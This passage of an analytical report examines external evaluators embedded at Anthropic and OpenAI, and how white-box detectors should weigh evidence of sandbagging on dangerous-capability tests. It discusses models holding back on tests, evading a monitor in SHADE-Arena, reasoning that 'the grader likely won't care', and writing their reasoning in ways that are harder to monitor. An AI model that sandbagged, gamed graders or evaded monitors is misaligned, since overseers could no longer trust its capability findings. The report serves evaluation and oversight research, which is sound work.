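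OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The table summarises what Anthropic and OpenAI have each arranged. The details for Anthropic come from NDTV, and those for OpenAI come from Mother Jones, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms.

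| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Lowest tier, so it needs approval to publish |
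| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with code, datasets, results of training runs and queries to checkpoints | OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to and may withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
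| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.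 Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms do not fulfil the promise.

Anthropic's programme has also drawn criticism. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it model access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

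Most of this work concerns whether models act against their developers' wishes and whether safeguards would catch them. SecureBio's review is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Goodfire studies model internals, but mainly to help OpenAI improve its training. The programmes could still make it easier to check capability scores, because an evaluator who already has an office, an account and a set of checkpoints would need only a few more permissions to run a probe or fine-tune a suspect model.

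The ban on showing METR the architecture of Anthropic's models could be an obstacle to white-box access, because a raw activation reveals the length of the model's vectors. An interface that returned only probe scores would avoid this. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is due to start in early December 2026. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide on each request. Transluce plans to publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

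## What a white-box result can change in a capability finding

An evaluator who has access to a model's activations, or permission to fine-tune it, still has to decide how much a white-box result should change the capability finding. None of the detectors described so far is accurate enough to prove that a model is sandbagging. A detector's result can still raise or lower the estimated probability of sandbagging, and an evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can calculate by how much.

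### From an alarm to a probability

The calculation needs three numbers. The prior, p, is the probability of sandbagging before the test. The detection rate, d, is the share of sandbagging models that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of other models that do. Then

P(sandbagging | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

P(sandbagging | no alarm) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

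Suppose that 1,000 models have low scores and 50 of them are sandbagging, so the prior is 5%, and that the detector catches 90% of the sandbaggers. The table compares two false-alarm rates. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Result | Sandbagging models | Other models | Probability of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 10% false alarms | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| No alarm, 10% false alarms | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
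| Alarm, 60% false alarms | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| No alarm, 60% false alarms | 5 | 380 | 1.3% |

Even if a white-box method wrongly flags only 10% of the models that aren't sandbagging, about two in three of its alarms are false, because those models outnumber the sandbaggers by 19 to 1. If it wrongly flags 60% of them, an alarm hardly changes the evaluator's estimate of how likely the model is to be sandbagging.

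An evaluator can accidentally create a high overall false-alarm rate by running a detector on several tasks. If the detector has a 10% false-alarm rate on each of nine independent tasks, an honest model has a 61% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In the AI Security Institute's blind test, the auditors accused two of the three benign models in their final verdicts, although three models are too few to estimate a rate.

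The detection rate matters most when the detector raises no alarm. If the detector caught only 30% of sandbaggers, with 10% false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of sandbagging from 5% to just 3.9%. If it caught only 10%, with the same false alarm rate, neither result would change the probability. Some of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on trained model organisms were nearly this uninformative.

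The prior also has a large effect. With the better detector, an alarm raises a prior of 1% to 8%, and a prior of 30% to 79%. An evaluator might justify a higher prior if a model's score fell during training for no known reason.

Whether a detector's result changes a decision depends on how much suspicion the evaluator needs before acting. If the evaluator would order further tests at any probability above 2%, the 5% prior is already enough, and only a clean result could change the plan. If the evaluator needs a probability above 20% to delay a release, only an alarm from the better detector would cause a delay.

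The probability that a model is sandbagging differs from the probability that it has a dangerous capability, because a sandbagging model might withhold too little to matter. If half of sandbagging models would cross the threshold at full effort, a 32% probability of sandbagging means a 16% probability that the model is sandbagging to hide a capability above the threshold. A white-box result that shows no sign of sandbagging does not rule out that a poor prompt or a missing tool lowered the model's score.

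### Why the real error rates are unknown

To measure a detection rate for natural sandbagging, researchers would need confirmed cases of a frontier model holding back on a capability test without being trained or instructed to. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each searched transcripts of their own tests and found no clear case. Detection rates from model organisms are a poor substitute, because they did not reliably carry over even from models prompted to sandbag to models trained to do so.

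The false-alarm rate is hard to measure because researchers would need frontier models that they knew to be failing honestly on dangerous tasks, and nobody can verify that a failure is honest. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, researchers would have to test 29 independent honest models to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%. Successive versions of one model are not independent, because they share much of their training.

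Using several detectors helps only if their errors are unrelated. Two independent alarms, each as reliable as the better detector in the table, would raise the probability from 5% to 81%, but two detectors that respond to the same odd writing habit provide little more evidence than one. Weak agreement between detectors is not reassuring either. Anthropic found that a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with an activation verbaliser on Claude Mythos 5, as on Mythos Preview, although both could distinguish tests from real use. This suggests that the two may detect different kinds of awareness, or that one or both may be noisy or biased.

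### What an evaluator can do after an alarm

Further elicitation is usually the best response to a white-box alarm. If it raises the score on new questions, the evaluator can use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. If it does not, the alarm remains unexplained.

The evaluator can also repeat the test under other conditions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 under different conditions on SHADE-Arena, where an agent must complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. With extended reasoning switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16% of runs, compared with 26% for the older Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 could plan in a hidden scratchpad, it succeeded in 46%. Anthropic judged that the low score was "almost certainly" not sandbagging, because the model had scored well in other settings. That does not rule out the possibility that the model held back only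 in some settings, but the 46% is evidence of the capability either way.

Evaluators can also vary the conditions by testing earlier versions of a model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered the scores of every version it tested during training, including "helpful-only" versions, which were not trained to refuse harmful requests. If a model began to sandbag late in training, its earlier versions' scores would be unaffected, but it could still hide anything it had learned since those versions.

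When more testing does not resolve the doubt, the evaluator can report a range. The lower end is what the model has demonstrated. The upper end needs a stated basis, such as a comparable model's score or the number of failed questions for which the model's activations contained the right answer. If a model scored 40% and the evaluator could not rule out 75%, a 60% threshold for requiring safeguards falls within the range, so the test does not justify omitting them. Anthropic treated the SHADE-Arena score of 46% as an approximate upper bound, though a better prompt or scaffold might have raised it.

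Some tests give no usable range. A helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to suggest that it had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. An evaluator could use the same label for a low score that followed an unexplained alarm.

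The most cautious response is to treat the capability as present and add the safeguards. Anthropic does this for CB-1, its name for the risk that a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it has "conservatively treated" several models as passing and applies the safeguards to them. It did not do this because it suspected sandbagging, but the same policy would make sandbagging on CB-1 tests pointless, since a low score would not remove the safeguards.

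This caution has a drawback, because safeguards can block harmless work. Anthropic accepts that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general release of Mythos 5.1, block some. A developer that added such filters after every alarm from a detector with 60% false alarms would restrict many models unnecessarily.

### How developers have treated possible sandbagging

Anthropic's system cards regularly include a check for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. The table covers four cards from 2026. The rules for selecting transcripts for human review varied, so the counts are not directly comparable.

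| Model | Transcripts checked | Notable transcripts | Part played by internal evidence in the capability conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 1,000 | No explicit sandbagging | Limited support |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 2,440 | 9 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 850 | 18 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 800 | 1 | None |

Section 6.4.3 of the Opus 4.6 card combines the transcript check with the comparison of scores across training. The steered biology test supported Anthropic's conclusion from the transcripts but did not change it. Opus 4.6 had by then roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out its next AI research threshold. Anthropic therefore ruled out that threshold mainly on its staff's judgement of the model's work on long, complex tasks, including a survey of 16 employees. Steering a benchmark would not have tested that judgement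 directly.

Anthropic's main argument was that current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down their intention. How reassuring this is depends on how often they would do so. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly include an example if a sandbagging model wrote down its plan in 1% of transcripts, but if the rate were one in 1,000, the sample would miss it 37% of the time, even with a perfect grader. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, argues that nobody should count on models continuing to reveal such plans, and expects the check to fail when it matters most. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging without written evidence of intent may become a larger concern in more capable models.

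The check on Mythos 5 was less reassuring and turned up nine notable transcripts. Most of the check's transcripts came from biology tests on a helpful-only version, which should have tried its hardest. In two of the notable ones, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and escape DNA suppliers' screening, and it wrote that it should not optimise too hard for evasion. In six others, the model considered refusing before it decided to do the task. In the ninth, a model declined to use an unfair shortcut.

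Anthropic writes that this "adds some uncertainty" to its biology conclusions but thinks the effect was probably small, because the model did not seem to do materially worse work after expressing its doubts and usually pointed out weaknesses in its answers. Several of the tests that mattered most to the conclusions were also harmless enough that such doubts should not arise. These arguments are reasonable, but they all depend on what the model wrote and did. Fine-tuning the model on a solved example of the screening task, or reading its activations during that task, would have tested them more directly, but Anthropic does not report doing either. It also says its finding that Mythos 5 could not replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons is much less clear than the same finding for earlier models.

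In 16 of the 18 notable transcripts from Opus 5, the model found a way to score extra points and declined because it would be cheating. This lowers a score without hiding a dangerous capability, so a grader that looks only for deliberate loss of points will raise false alarms. In one of the other two, the model noticed weaknesses in its answer to a DNA screening task and decided not to mention them. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

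For Mythos 5.1, the grader scored no transcript above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and the one strange transcript was garbled output. But Anthropic found that the model was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. A search of written transcripts is less reassuring for a model with that skill.

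*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the models they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview graded Mythos 5. A simple way to check for this would be to have another developer's model grade the same transcripts.

Anthropic examined activations from early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but to study conduct rather than capability. An AI investigator used an activation verbaliser to search transcripts that other monitors had flagged. On an expense-auditing task, the verbaliser's output for Opus 5 included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. Anthropic calls its separate checks for sandbagging "black-box". An obvious next step would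 be to run the same investigator on transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, although the verbaliser's descriptions would need the same controls as those of an activation oracle.

OpenAI based its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on what the model did, so it did not need internal evidence to rule out sandbagging. The Astra system card uses the chain of thought, which is behavioural evidence, to judge failures. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi criticises the system card for an earlier OpenAI model as thin compared with Anthropic's, and doubts that its tests would have detected new dangerous capabilities.

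Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety proposes a general method and makes no finding about sandbagging in any particular model. Its safety buffer doesn't require evidence from a model's internals.

### Tests of maturity

Evaluators need a way to judge when a white-box method is ready to influence a capability finding. The European Code of Practice covers access to activations but sets no minimum accuracy for detectors. The table lists six tests based on the experiments in earlier sections, with the evidence that comes closest to meeting each one.

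| Test | What a method must do | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen models | Work on models that its developers did not use to build or tune it, with the threshold fixed in advance | Soopal and colleagues' probe met its preset standard on one of five held-out pairs of models |
| Untaught behaviour | Detect underperformance that nobody trained or told the model to show | No confirmed case of sandbagging to test on |
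| Blind conditions | Give the right verdict when the evaluator does not know the answer | The auditors in the blind test were right about two of five models |
| Frontier scale | Work on a current leading model and on long tasks | Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice biology questions, with no known sandbagging to find |
| Known error rates | Have measured rates of detection and false alarms, with margins of error, on models like the one under test | The blind test and its trial game used ten models and one team |
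| A real decision | Change a capability finding, or support one that would have changed if the result had been different | Steering gave limited support to Anthropic's finding on Opus 4.6 |

A method that passes one test may fail another. A probe might have well-measured error rates on small password-locked models and still fail on a frontier model that sandbags without having been taught to. The untaught-behaviour test is especially hard to pass, because researchers may be unable to confirm natural sandbagging without the kind of method they are testing.

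Accidents in training can provide partial substitutes. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model repeatedly calculate a triangle's area as 24 and then answer 48. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48. An attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to an output, led back to a feature for answering 48 that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle returned "the standard answer is 48". The tools helped explain why a frontier model was giving a wrong answer that nobody had intended to teach it.

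This case differs from sandbagging because the model had no apparent reason to hide its ability and wrote the correct answer openly in its reasoning, so an evaluator could have noticed the problem without any white-box tool. A harder trial would remove the reasoning and ask investigators who did not know about the faulty answer keys to find the affected problems among ordinary mistakes. A developer could run such a trial on its own frontier models whenever it found errors in its training data.

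To meet the real-decision test, a developer would have to say in advance what it would do in response to each result. For example, it might commit to fine-tuning a model on solved examples if a probe raised an alarm on a required biology test, and to treating the capability as present if the alarm remained unexplained. Anthropic published no such commitment for the steering experiment on Opus 4.6, so an outsider cannot tell what it would have done if the biology scores had risen.
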